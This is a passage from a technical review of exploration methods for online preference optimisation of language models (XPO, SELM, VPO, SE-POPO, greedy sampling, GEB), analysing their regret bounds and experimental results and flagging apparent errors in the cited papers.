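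The theorem covers responses generated token by token, and any other process in which only the starting point is random. Appending a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the formula linking rewards to log-ratios holds for each whole response. If random events intervene, such as a user's replies in a conversation, the formula no longer holds for each sequence, and Xie and colleagues don't expect the DPO loss to work without changes.

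### Where concentration enters

XPO computes no error bound while it runs. The concentration inequalities appear only in its proof and in the recommended value of α derived there.

The proof starts from an exact identity. For any policy π_t, the shortfall J(π⋆) − J(π_t) is the sum of two terms:

- O_t = β E[log π_t(ỹ | x) − log π⋆(ỹ | x)], with ỹ drawn from π_ref. This is negative when π_t gives reference responses less probability than the optimal policy does, which is to say when π_t is optimistic.
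- E_t, the average error in the policy's implicit reward gap between a response from π_t and one from π_ref.

To see how α balances these two terms, use VPO's scale for α and treat the optimistic term as an exact expectation. Because π_t minimises the biased loss and π⋆ is also in the class, αO_t is at most L_DPO(π⋆) − L_DPO(π_t). The implicit reward gaps of π⋆ are the true ones, so this is a log-likelihood ratio between a candidate and the truth. The martingale argument given earlier for finite classes applies directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

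O_t ≤ (1/α) · [ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) − Σ (p_s − p⋆_s)² ],

where p_s and p⋆_s are the win probabilities on past pair s under π_t and under the true reward.

This bound replaces the confidence width. A policy may fail to be optimistic, but only by 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/α, and the allowance shrinks as its past errors grow. The error E_t depends on the same past errors. As with the ratio U, it is at most an unfamiliarity measure for the new pair times the square root of the squared gap errors on past pairs. The inequality ab ≤ a²/2 + b²/2, suitably scaled, splits this product into a part that the negative sum cancels and a part proportional to α times the squared unfamiliarity. Adding up all rounds leaves

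Regret(T) ≤ 2T ln(|Π|/δ)/α + α · D/(4κ²),

up to lower-order terms, where D is the total squared unfamiliarity and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted gaps. The first term is the cost of too little optimism and the second the cost of too much. They are equal when α = κ√(8T ln(|Π|/δ)/D), which makes the regret proportional to √(D · T · ln(|Π|/δ))/κ. In XPO's analysis, coverability and a logarithm of T take the place of D.

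The proof needs a second inequality because XPO uses sampled reference responses instead of the expectation. It applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales, to the average of log π(ỹ_i) − log π⋆(ỹ_i). Like Hoeffding's inequality, this requires a known range, which comes from the same bound on the log-ratios that gave the two-response loss a minimum. The error in round t is of order V_max√(ln(|Π|T/δ)/t), and summing over rounds gives the same √T rate.

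### How SELM differs

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss from a slightly different starting point. Its method, SELM, adds α · max r(x, y) to the objective for fitting the reward, which favors reward functions whose best response scores highly. It then measures that reward relative to a response from π_ref and includes the KL penalty. Subtracting the reference response's reward removes the unidentifiable shift, as VPO's constraint does when π_cal = π_ref, so the result is again the DPO loss plus αβ E[log π(y | x)] over reference responses.

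SELM as implemented differs from XPO in two ways. First, it forms training pairs from one new response per prompt and the two already in the dataset, as COPO later did. Second, it replaces the reference policy after each round with the newly trained model, whereas XPO's analysis keeps π_ref fixed. The optimistic term therefore pushes each model away from what its immediate predecessor would generate, and the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original model.

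SELM's regret bound follows XPO's proof and applies to a theoretical version of the algorithm that is closer to XPO than to the version tested. The bound grows like √T but includes a factor e^(R_max), where R_max limits the log-ratio |log(π/π_ref)| without the factor β. A reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 corresponds to a difference of 10 between log-ratios, so R_max must be at least 5 and could be around 10. Taken literally, the bound therefore depends exponentially on 1/β, which XPO's bound avoids.

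Zhang and colleagues also argue that the extra term makes exploration selective by steering the model away from responses with low implicit reward, whereas DPO favours unseen responses indiscriminately. Their two supporting results add no separate evidence of selectivity, because both show only that the term lowers the probability of reference responses. The first rewrites the term's gradient as an average over the current policy's responses, each weighted by exp(−implicit reward/β), which is largest for responses with low implicit reward. But the implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), so this weight is π_ref/π, which converts an average over π into one over π_ref. The second is a theorem about the policy that minimises the implicit reward subject to a KL penalty, and that policy is exactly π_ref.

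### Differentiable, but not convex

The biased losses can train a language model because their gradients are easy to compute. The optimistic term needs only log π(y | x) for sampled responses, which ordinary training already calculates. The KL penalty makes the highest achievable value β log Z(x), a smoothed maximum. Without the penalty, that value would be the maximum reward over all responses, which has a kink wherever two responses tie for the highest reward. Xie and colleagues note that, for a suitable α and a policy of the standard exponential form, their loss approaches the usual global-optimism objective as β goes to zero.

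The loss is smooth, but its minimum can still be hard to find. The maximum-likelihood loss and β log Z(x) are both convex functions of the reward, and the optimistic loss subtracts the second from the first, so the result may not be convex. In the two-response example, the data contribute a curvature of about n/4 near even odds, and the optimistic term contributes −α/(4β). The loss is therefore not convex there until n exceeds about α/β. For α = 100, that is 1,000 comparisons when β = 0.1 and 10,000 when β = 0.01. According to Xie and colleagues, the loss becomes convex when β is above roughly the reward range, and they expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks.

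This can defeat the purpose of the loss. The optimistic term is highest when the policy equals π_ref, so its gradient there is zero, apart from sampling noise. Once the data move the policy away from π_ref, the term amplifies that move, whichever direction it takes. Suppose training starts from π_ref after B has lost a single comparison to A. With α = 100, the loss is about 80 lower if the policy favours B than if it favours A. But the only gradient at the start comes from that comparison, and it lowers B's probability. Once π(B) is below 0.1, the optimistic term pushes it down further. Gradient descent therefore ends at A after B has lost once, although it was supposed to take about 80 defeats.

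In the example where passive exploration fails, sampling noise pushes the policy in the right direction, but very weakly. The sampled reference responses are all likely to be the worse response, so the optimistic term raises the odds of the better one. If the model's parameter is the log-odds of the better response, the gradient is proportional to that response's probability, which starts at ε. The number of plain gradient descent steps needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε, which is exponential in 1/β. Optimisers that rescale small gradients, such as Adam, would need fewer steps, and in a large network other examples also move the same parameters. But XPO's theorem is about the number of comparisons needed, and it assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. It shows that few comparisons can be enough, but doesn't guarantee that gradient training will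 find the policy that makes use of them.

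## Does optimism choose useful comparisons, and is it always needed?

Even a learner that minimises an optimistic loss exactly can waste its comparisons. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so a response's optimistic reward is always relative to some other response. The learner has to compare those two responses to reduce the uncertainty in that difference, and optimism alone doesn't ensure that it does.

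### When optimism compares the wrong responses

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that VPO can fail in this way for an exponentially long time. Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. A has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. VPO starts from the reference policy, which produces each response a third of the time. The calibration policy π_cal, against which VPO measures rewards, produces A more than half the time. The only prior information about the rewards is that they lie between 0 and r_max, and VPO compares one pair of responses per round.

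1. With probability 4/9, neither of the first two samples is A.
2. The data then contain no information about A's reward relative to the others. VPO favours reward functions under which some policy does much better than π_cal, so it gives A a reward of 0 and gives B or C a reward of r_max.
3. The best policy for these rewards produces A with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)). The next pair almost certainly omits A too, and the learner is back at the second step.

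The chance that this continues for ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds is at least 16%. If r_max/β is at least 3, the policy's value is at least 1/2 below the optimal value in all these rounds after the first, for any α. With r_max = 1, ½ · exp(r_max/β) is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 240 million at β = 0.05.

The optimistic term causes this failure by driving the policy away from A, and comparing B with C can't correct the estimate of A's reward. Poor coverage caused passive exploration to fail in Xie and colleagues' example, but it can't explain this failure because the reference policy often produces A. A few dozen comparisons between the reference policy's responses would identify A as the best.

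The example depends on a very small first batch. If the learner collected 10 pairs in the first round, the chance that none included A would be only 0.03%. The proof also requires π_cal to favour A, but VPO can get stuck in a similar way with π_cal = π_ref, as in the earlier two-response example.

XPO and the theoretical version of SELM draw one of the two responses from π_ref instead. To show how this can fail, Li and Yan change the rewards to 0 for A, r_max for B and r_max − 2 for C. The reference policy produces B and C with probability 1/M each and otherwise produces A, so nearly every comparison is B or C against A. With r_max = 10, B wins 99.995% of these comparisons and C wins 99.97%. Until B or C loses a comparison, the optimistic loss gives both a reward of r_max, and the policy produces them equally often. Comparing B and C directly would separate them quickly, since B beats C 88%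 of the time.

Li and Yan prove that, with a fixed positive probability, this situation lasts for M rounds or ½ · exp(r_max) rounds, whichever is smaller. With r_max = 10 and M = 20,000, that is about 11,000 rounds. They prove that the shortfall is at least 0.01 per round, and it is close to 1 when β is small. The exponential dependence on the reward range in XPO's guarantee therefore reflects a real weakness of comparing against a fixed, poor policy.

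Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the comparison policy on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using DPO without an optimistic term. After three rounds, the model beat the initial model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. The two methods were almost level after two rounds. The table of average rewards appears to contradict the third-round result, since it lists −2.63 for the first method and −0.02 for the second. But the main results list −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, so the two entries are probably swapped.

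### Comparing each policy with its predecessor

Li and Yan fix the problem by changing the comparison policy every round. To choose the next policy, the learner measures optimistic rewards relative to the current policy π_t, by maximising

−L(r) + α_t · ( J⋆(r) − E[r(x, y)] ), with y drawn from π_t.

It then compares a response from the new policy π_{t+1} with one from π_t. Wu and colleagues' Algorithm 1 pairs responses the same way, because it averages its bonus over π_t.

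This rule handles both examples. If the current policy produces mostly B and C, A's reward relative to theirs is the most uncertain. The learner therefore gives A a high optimistic reward and compares it with B or C. In the other example, the policy soon stops producing the poor response A, and the learner compares B with C.

The regret of this method grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), and the other factors are polynomial in r_max and the number of responses. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. The proof assumes that whenever people clearly prefer one response to another, the reference policy is at most M times as likely to produce the worse one. Poor coverage then increases the regret by only a factor of M^β, which is about 4 for M = 1,000,000 and β = 0.1.

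The theorem covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and nothing learned about one response carries over to similar ones. One term of the bound grows with the square of the number of responses. With 10 responses and the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, that term alone exceeds the worst possible regret for the first 117,000 rounds. The result shows that the exponential factors are avoidable, but its sample sizes don't apply to language models.

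### SE-POPO: optimism about win rates

Chen and colleagues address the dependence on the reward range differently. The exponential factor appears only when a proof converts errors in win probabilities into errors in reward gaps. Their method, SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), avoids this conversion while the gaps are large.

It uses a subroutine, POPO, which draws one response from the current policy and the other from a fixed policy called the sampler, π_sam. POPO controls the preference regret

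Σ_{t=1}^{T} E[ P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ],

where y⋆ comes from the policy with the highest reward, y from π_t and y′ from the sampler. This is the number of wins against the sampler that the learner forgoes. To keep it small, POPO adds the predicted win rate to the likelihood and maximises

−L_DPO(π) + α E[ σ( β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)) ) ],

with y drawn from π and y′ from π_sam. The logistic function keeps the second term below α. XPO's optimistic term, by contrast, falls without limit as the policy gives reference responses less and less probability.

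Generating y during training proved very slow, so the experiments omit its log-ratio. The remaining term, σ(−β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))), needs only stored responses from the sampler, and the policy increases it by making those responses less likely. Chen and colleagues prove that omitting the log-ratio changes the exploration term by at most β/2 times the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy under r from π_ref.

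The bound on preference regret is

√( d · T · log(T/d) · log(N/δ) ) + β · T · C_KL,

up to a constant, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C_KL is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from π_ref. Its proof bounds errors in win probabilities directly, so the slope of the logistic function never enters. The theorem's printed formula for α shrinks like 1/√T, although the balancing argument given earlier for XPO requires α to grow like √T. The fraction is probably upside down.

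Low preference regret against a weak sampler doesn't guarantee a good policy. If two responses have rewards 5 and 6 units higher than the sampler's, always choosing the worse one loses one unit of reward but lowers the win rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Once the sampler's responses are as good as the worse of the two, their win rates against it are 50% and 73%, and the learner can easily tell them apart.

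SE-POPO therefore runs POPO repeatedly, using the policy from each run as the sampler for the next. Suppose the best response's reward is 10 higher than the sampler's, so it practically always wins. A policy whose win rate is within 10 percentage points of the best response's wins at least 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward about 2.2 higher than the sampler's. Each run can thus improve the sampler's reward by a constant amount until little room for improvement is left.

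At that point, win rates do determine rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response y′, then

r⋆(y⋆) − r⋆(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [ P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ],

where y⋆ is the best response and R_max is the width of the reward range. There are two cases. If y⋆ is at most 1 better than y, both gaps to y′ lie between −1 and 2, where the logistic slope is at least 0.105. If y⋆ is more than 1 better, its win probability is higher by at least 0.149, and the reward difference can't exceed R_max.

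The same principle applies to estimating a large gap. Measuring a gap of 10 to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 direct comparisons. If intermediate responses each improve on the last by 2, a total of about 950 comparisons between adjacent responses gives the same precision.

With R_max runs, rounded up, SE-POPO finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the highest achievable after a number of comparisons of order

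d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²,

ignoring further logarithms. XPO's bound implies a number that grows like e^(4R_max), which exceeds R_max⁷ for every reward range. The new bound is still large. For d = 10, R_max = 5, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, it comes to about 50 million comparisons with the unspecified constant set to 1.

The theorem also makes two restrictive assumptions. Win probabilities must be linear in known features, although an appendix extends the result to more general classes, and β must shrink faster than 1/√T to keep the term β · T · C_KL from growing too large. For example, if the reference policy produces the best response with probability e^(−10), C_KL is 10, and at β = 0.1 the term equals T, the worst possible preference regret. SE-POPO's guarantee therefore applies to maximizing reward with almost no KL penalty. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential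 factors forces a slower rate as β grows, and SE-POPO's result is compatible with this because its β tends to zero.

### Why a KL penalty makes regret quadratic

With a substantial KL penalty, small errors in the reward cause little loss. The derivation of DPO showed that, on each prompt, a policy π falls short of the optimal policy π⋆ by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). This divergence is zero at π⋆ and rises only quadratically near it.

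To see how reward errors enter, let e(y) be the estimated reward of y minus its true reward, and let π_λ be the best policy for the reward r⋆ + λe. Then π_0 is the optimal policy and π_1 is the learner's. Differentiating the divergence with respect to λ and integrating gives

J(π⋆) − J(π_1) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ λ · Var_λ(e) dλ,

where Var_λ(e) is the variance of the error over responses from π_λ. For example, take two equally good responses that π_ref produces equally often. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.02 in their reward gap costs 0.0005, and an error of 0.04 costs 0.002. Without the penalty, the learner would simply pick the response with the higher estimate, and its shortfall could be as large as the error.

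Because the sum of squared errors grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, Zhao and colleagues obtain a regret bound of order (1/β) · log(NT/δ) times the eluder dimension for a learner that observes rewards directly. Earlier analyses discarded the KL terms, which left a sum of unsquared errors and a √T rate.

Their proof uses optimism at one particular point. The integral involves every policy between π⋆ and the learner's own, but the learner collects data only from its own. If the estimate is nowhere too low, e is never negative. Increasing λ then moves the policy towards responses with larger errors, so the average of e² is largest under the learner's own policy. This gives

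J(π⋆) − J(π_1) ≤ (1/(2β)) · E[e(y)²], with y drawn from the learner's policy.

Zhao and colleagues obtain the same inequality without the factor of ½. If the learner instead underrates a good response, its policy seldom produces that response, though policies near π⋆ often do. The learner's shortfall is then large even though its errors on its own responses are small.

### Guarantees without a bonus

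A KL penalty also limits how far π⋆ and the learner's policy can be from each other. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use this to prove logarithmic regret for an algorithm with no bonus at all. In each round, it fits the reward by maximum likelihood, computes the best policy for that estimate, and compares one response from this policy with one from π_ref. With rewards between 0 and 1, the variance formula leads to the result in three steps:

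1. Every policy π_λ is optimal for some reward between 0 and 1, so it produces any response at most e^(1/β) times as often as π_ref does.
2. The variance of the error under π_λ is therefore at most e^(1/β) times its variance under π_ref.
3. For any fixed response y, the average of (e(y) − e(y′))² over responses y′ from π_ref is at least the variance under π_ref. Each comparison is therefore at least that informative on average.

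A round's regret is thus at most e^(1/β)/(2β) times the expected squared gap error on the pair the learner compares. The arguments for finite classes then bound the total regret by order e^(1/β) · log(NT/δ) times the eluder dimension. The greedy-sampling paper proves the same rate for general preferences, which need not come from a reward function, where the best earlier rate was √T.

The regret bounds for greedy sampling and optimism both grow like log T, but they differ by a factor of e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 4.9 × 10⁸ at β = 0.05. In simulations with six responses and β = 1, where the theory predicts little difference, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimistic methods.

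This factor reconciles the result with the failure of passive exploration. In Xie and colleagues' example, greedy sampling also has to wait for π_ref to produce the better response, which takes about 260 rounds at β = 0.02. The greedy bound is consistent with this delay because it contains a factor of e^50 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ at that β. The logarithmic rate describes how regret grows eventually, so regret can still be very high in the early rounds.

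A small change to the example shows that the exponential factor is mostly unavoidable. Let the two responses have rewards 1 and 0, and let π_ref produce the better one with probability exp(−0.9/β). The optimal policy has a value about 0.1 higher than π_ref, but a learner that samples from π_ref needs on the order of ½ · exp(0.9/β) rounds to sample the better response. At β = 0.1, that is about 4,000 rounds.

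### How on-policy data improve coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO that uses no bonus and collects a large batch per round. It considers policies of the form π_ref(y | x) · exp(θᵀφ(x, y)), scaled to sum to one, where θ has length at most R. Since the log-ratio is the reward divided by β, R is roughly the size of the reward weights divided by β.

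Each batch must be larger than a coverage threshold C, up to factors that depend on the features and the confidence level. The threshold measures how poorly a policy within distance R of the optimum can cover the feature differences that matter under the optimal policy. If the first batch is above the threshold, the resulting estimate is close enough to the optimum that the next policy has better coverage. That policy's responses make the next batch more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until the noise within one batch limits it.

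To reach an error of ε in θ, online DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C · ln(R/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger. A learner restricted to pairs from π_ref needs about C/ε². With C = 100,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to about 460,000 for online DPO and 10 million for the restricted learner. Passive online learning can therefore need far fewer comparisons than offline learning, even without an exploration term.

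But the threshold can be of order e^R. For reward weights of size 1, R is about 1/β, so this is the same exponential factor as in greedy sampling. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the first batch can't avoid this factor, and cite the examples of Xie and colleagues among others. Kim and colleagues' result describes what happens once sampling from π_ref has produced some useful responses.

They also propose a way to remove the threshold without optimism. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen in advance to cover all feature directions. If the rewards are bounded, two rounds of order dR²/ε² comparisons each are then enough. This replaces the search for uncertain responses with a classical experimental design. Computing the fixed distribution requires a separate optimisation over all responses to every prompt,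 so the method is practical only when the list of candidate responses is manageable.

### Sampling where errors are costly

Wu and colleagues' paper on f-divergences contains another algorithm without a bonus, which chooses comparisons based on how much the optimal policy changes when the reward changes. For a penalty defined by a convex function f, the optimal policy is π_ref(y | x) · h(z), where h is the inverse of the derivative f′ and z is the reward divided by β, minus a constant that depends on the prompt. The algorithm samples from a policy π′ proportional to π_ref(y | x) · h′(z), which gives more weight to responses whose probability under the optimal policy is more sensitive to errors in their reward.

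For the KL penalty, h is an exponential function and equals its own derivative, so π′ is the learner's current policy. The algorithm draws both responses from this policy in slightly less than half the rounds. In the others, it draws one response from a policy proportional to π′ · exp(r) and the other from a policy proportional to π′ · exp(−r). When β = 0.1, these are the policies that would be optimal for the same estimated reward if β were 1/11 and 1/9, respectively.

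This mixture offsets the flatness of the logistic function at large reward gaps. Multiplying the probability of each pair under the mixture by the logistic slope at its gap gives π′(y)π′(y′), up to a constant for each prompt. The algorithm thus samples pairs with large gaps more often, by just enough to compensate for the smaller amount of information in each comparison. As a result, the reward estimate is most precise in the directions where an error lowers J the most.

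Wu and colleagues prove that, for the KL penalty, the shortfall eventually shrinks like d/(βT), with no exponential factor. But the guarantee is asymptotic and requires an estimate already close to the truth. In Xie and colleagues' example, the learner starts with an estimated gap of zero, so all three sampling policies equal π_ref and the learner waits as long as before for the better response. Even with a different estimate, the two variants can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e over the current policy.

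The derivative-based sampler is more distinctive with other penalties. If the penalty adds a chi-squared term to the KL divergence, the sampler gives a response whose probability has risen a hundredfold only 1.5 times as much weight, relative to π_ref, as one whose probability hasn't changed. In simulations with 10 responses and this penalty, the sampler did better than the optimistic algorithm, and greedy sampling was competitive with both.

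### When a bonus is worth having

The guarantees differ mainly in how they treat responses that π_ref rarely produces. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and leaves out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward class.

| Method | Responses compared | Guarantee | Effect of a small β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism with pair bonuses | Current and previous policy | Regret of order log T | Factor of 1/β |
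| Greedy sampling | Current policy and π_ref | Regret of order log T | Factor of e^(1/β) |
| Online DPO in large batches | Both from the current policy | Error shrinks by a constant factor per round | Batch size up to order e^(1/β) |
| Derivative-based sampling | Mixture around the current policy | Shortfall of order 1/T, eventually | Factor of 1/β, once estimates are accurate |

The exponential factors are worst cases, and the actual coverage of π_ref may be much better. Consider a response that is better than the alternatives by g and that π_ref produces with probability ε. The optimal policy produces it often only if ε is above about exp(−g/β), because otherwise the KL penalty outweighs the gain. A passive learner that makes n comparisons draws 2n responses, so it is likely to see this one only if ε is above about 1/(2n). A bonus helps find responses whose ε lies between these two limits.

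For g = 1 and 1,000 comparisons on one prompt, no response lies between the limits at β = 0.5, because any response worth producing has a reference probability of about 14% or more. At β = 0.1, the limits are about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 2,000, and at β = 0.05 the lower limit drops to 1 in 485 million.

Language models rarely receive 1,000 comparisons on a single prompt, but they can learn from similar prompts. If a model already gives a good kind of answer once in 50 samples, a batch of a few thousand prompts contains many examples of it, and passive updates can make it more common. If the model uses the approach it needs only once in a million samples, the same batch will probably contain no examples of it.

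## Do the practical losses favour uncertain responses, and do they improve models?

An exploration term can find such rare approaches only if it moves the policy towards responses the learner knows little about. Li and colleagues, who presented their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) at ICLR 2026, argue that the exploration term in the theory behind SELM and VPO fails to do this. In that theory, the learner fits the comparisons while favouring reward functions with a high J⋆(r), the best value any policy can reach. Li and colleagues claim that this value term has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty and pulls the policy back towards π_ref under several other penalties.

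### A derivative test for optimism

To avoid estimating uncertainty, Li and colleagues define optimism by the direction in which an exploration term pushes the policy. Let B(π) be the term, and let π_s be the mixture of past policies that produced the data. The term counts as optimistic if

∂/∂π_s(y | x) [ ∂B/∂π(y | x) ] < 0.

The inner derivative is the push towards making y more likely. The condition requires this push to be weaker for responses that past policies produced more often. Because π_s can't be computed directly, π_ref takes its place.

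SELM and XPO add the term −E[log π(y | x)] to the DPO objective, with y drawn from π_ref. The term's derivative with respect to π(y | x) is −π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x), which becomes more negative as π_ref rises, so the term favours responses that are rare under π_ref, as an uncertainty bonus should. If the policy gives two responses a probability of 0.1 each, and π_ref gives them 0.5 and 0.05, the derivatives are −5 and −0.5. Both are negative, but probabilities must sum to one, so the response that is rarer under π_ref gains probability relative to the more common one.

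### Why the value term disappears under KL

Lemma 3.1 of Li and colleagues concerns the value term before anyone has adapted it for training. For one prompt, that term is

J⋆(r) = β log Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The practical losses replace the reward with the policy's log-ratio, r = β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO. The sum in the value term then becomes Σ π_ref · (π/π_ref) = 1, so the term equals β log 1 = 0 and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

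This substitution leaves out the constant β log Z(x). Omitting it is harmless in the DPO loss, but β log Z(x) is the value the term is supposed to measure, so leaving it out sets every reward function's value to zero.

The effect is easy to see with two responses, A and B, to which π_ref gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Let β be 0.1, and consider a reward function that puts B ahead by 1. Comparisons can't distinguish the following three versions of it:

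| Version | Reward of A | Reward of B | Best achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Shifted as in Lemma 3.1 | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Shifted as in VPO, with π_cal = π_ref | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

A reward function that rates A and B equally has a value of 0 under either shift. The lemma's shift therefore doesn't favour either function, but VPO's favours the one under which trying B brings a gain. Cen and colleagues' calibration constraint and SELM's subtraction of a reference response's reward both preserve this preference.

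The lemma is therefore correct, but it applies to a loss that neither method uses. Li and colleagues accept that the implemented versions work, but object that the rejected responses used in practice don't match VPO's idealised distribution π_cal. The constraint can be met with any fixed π_cal, though, because adding a constant to the rewards can always bring their average to zero. Rejected responses do break one condition of the theory, which requires π_cal to be independent of the algorithm.

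### Other divergences

Li and colleagues extend the argument to penalties of the form E[f(π/π_ref)], where f is a convex function and the average is over responses from π_ref. With q for the ratio π/π_ref, the same substitution turns the value term into

β E[ q·f′(q) − f(q) ].

For the forward KL divergence, which reverses the order of the two policies, the term equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) up to a constant. For the Hellinger distance, it is proportional to E[√q]. Both expressions are highest when π = π_ref, so the term discourages exploration in both cases.

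Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 makes the same claim for a wider class that includes the chi-squared divergence, f(q) = (q − 1)², but it is wrong in that case. The term becomes β E[q² − 1], which is zero at π_ref and positive everywhere else. The proof finds the only stationary point without checking whether it is a maximum or a minimum. For chi-squared it is a minimum, and the uncorrected term even passes their own test for optimism.

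VPO's constraint also removes the problem for the other penalties. If π_cal = π_ref, the reference policy has an average reward of zero and incurs no penalty, so its value is zero. The best policy's value is then its gain over π_ref, which can't be negative under any divergence. This argument uses nothing specific to KL, although Li and colleagues say that the earlier adaptations don't extend beyond KL.

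### GEB's replacement terms

GEB keeps the formula q·f′(q) − f(q) but replaces the ratio q with a function u that decreases as π(y | x) rises. Under a KL penalty, the term reduces to the average of u over responses from π_ref. Leaving out constants, the three versions that Li and colleagues tested are:

- a linear term, −E[π(y | x)];
- a reciprocal term, E[1/π(y | x)];
- an arctanh term, E[arctanh(1 − π(y | x))].

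All three lower the probability of responses that π_ref often produces. Li and colleagues count the implemented forms of SELM, XPO, VPO and POPO as further cases of GEB. SELM and XPO correspond to u = 1 − log π. VPO fits only if π_cal gives more weight to responses that are common under π_ref. If π_cal is unrelated to π_ref, the derivative in the test is zero, but their theorem requires it to be negative.

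These terms behave very differently on long responses. When a response has probability e^(−100), the gradient of the linear term is about e^(−100) times that of log π, so the term has no practical effect. The gradient of the reciprocal term is e^100 times larger than that of log π. Both terms need a rescaled probability, such as a per-token average, to be usable. At the small probabilities of whole responses, arctanh(1 − π) is almost exactly ½ log(2/π), so the arctanh term is the SELM and XPO term with half the weight.

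### Is a low reference probability a sign of uncertainty?

Before the first update, π_ref has produced all the learner's data, so a response that is rare under π_ref is also rare in the data. Later policies add their own responses, so a response that is rare under π_ref can become common in the data. Suppose π_ref produces a response once in a thousand samples, and the learner has since compared it 1,000 times. A bonus based on counts would have shrunk by a factor of about 32 since the first comparison, but one based on a fixed π_ref would still treat the response as rare.

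GEB's algorithm can optionally replace π_ref with the newly trained policy after each round. As printed, it draws both responses from π_ref, so without this option it would never collect data from the improved policy. With the option, the term moves each policy away from the previous one but ignores older data, so a response sampled many times two rounds ago can count as unexplored again.

Rarity also differs from uncertainty at the start. An unusual paraphrase of a well-understood answer has a low probability, but the learner can still predict its reward. Length has an even larger effect. If each token typically has a probability of 0.5, adding 50 tokens divides a response's probability by about 10¹⁵ without making its quality that much harder to predict. The elliptical bonus is closer to a measure of uncertainty because it depends on which differences past comparisons have covered.

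The derivative test also doesn't measure the size of the term. A confidence width must be large enough to cover the likely error, but GEB's condition holds for any positive weight, even 10⁻⁸. A term that passes the test pushes in a reasonable direction early on, but it may not make the reward estimate optimistic.

### Win rates in GEB's tests

Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a fixed reward model as the preference oracle. They measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on held-out prompts from the same dataset. The table shows win rates under a KL penalty, with standard deviations for the repeated runs.

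| Method | Llama-3-8B, main run | Llama-3-8B, five runs | Mistral-7B, main run | Mistral-7B, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.11 | 72.89 ± 0.86 | 78.42 | 77.49 ± 1.32 |
| Uncorrected value term | 73.11 | – | 78.42 | – |
| SELM | 74.19 | – | 77.56 | – |
| XPO | 72.40 | – | 79.71 | – |
| VPO | 71.61 | – | 78.57 | – |
| GEB, linear | 74.34 | 73.90 ± 1.10 | 81.00 | 80.60 ± 0.96 |
| GEB, reciprocal | 74.76 | 74.36 ± 0.92 | 80.00 | 79.69 ± 1.10 |
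| GEB, arctanh | 74.98 | 74.55 ± 1.02 | 79.71 | 79.60 ± 1.01 |

The row for the uncorrected value term has the same scores, average rewards and outside benchmark results as DPO. DPO's score varies enough between runs that two independent training runs would almost never agree this closely on both models. The row therefore probably repeats the DPO result, since the lemma makes the two losses identical, so it shouldn't count as experimental support for the lemma.

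Tests with other divergences did use a different loss. The uncorrected term scored below DPO in three of four cases, as the theory predicts. But one of these results, a win rate of 68.17 and an average reward of 0.7591 for Llama under the Hellinger distance, is identical to the result for reciprocal GEB under forward KL, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

The repeated runs are the best evidence that GEB improves on DPO. GEB's average advantage under KL is 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama and 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral. Across both models and three divergences, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO have a p-value below 0.05.

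The evidence that GEB beats the earlier exploratory methods is much weaker, because Li and colleagues ran those methods only once. SELM's single run on Llama scored above linear GEB's five-run average. Li and colleagues say that SELM and XPO have the same exploration term, yet XPO scored 1.8 points below SELM on Llama and 2.2 points above it on Mistral. Implementation differences and random variation therefore change scores by about as much as the gains under discussion.

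Tuning may have widened the gap in the main runs. Li and colleagues tried five exploration weights and used the best, while DPO has no exploration weight to tune. Even if the weight made no difference, picking the best of five runs with a standard deviation of 1 point would raise the score by about 1.2 points on average. New runs at the chosen weight would avoid this bias, which is another reason to prefer the repeated results.

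### What may have produced GEB's gains

Li and colleagues apply the exploration term only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. They justify this by saying that rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But the term lowers the probability of the responses it applies to, so if they are right, it would push the policy out of these unfamiliar regions. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones, and the restricted term strengthens this effect.

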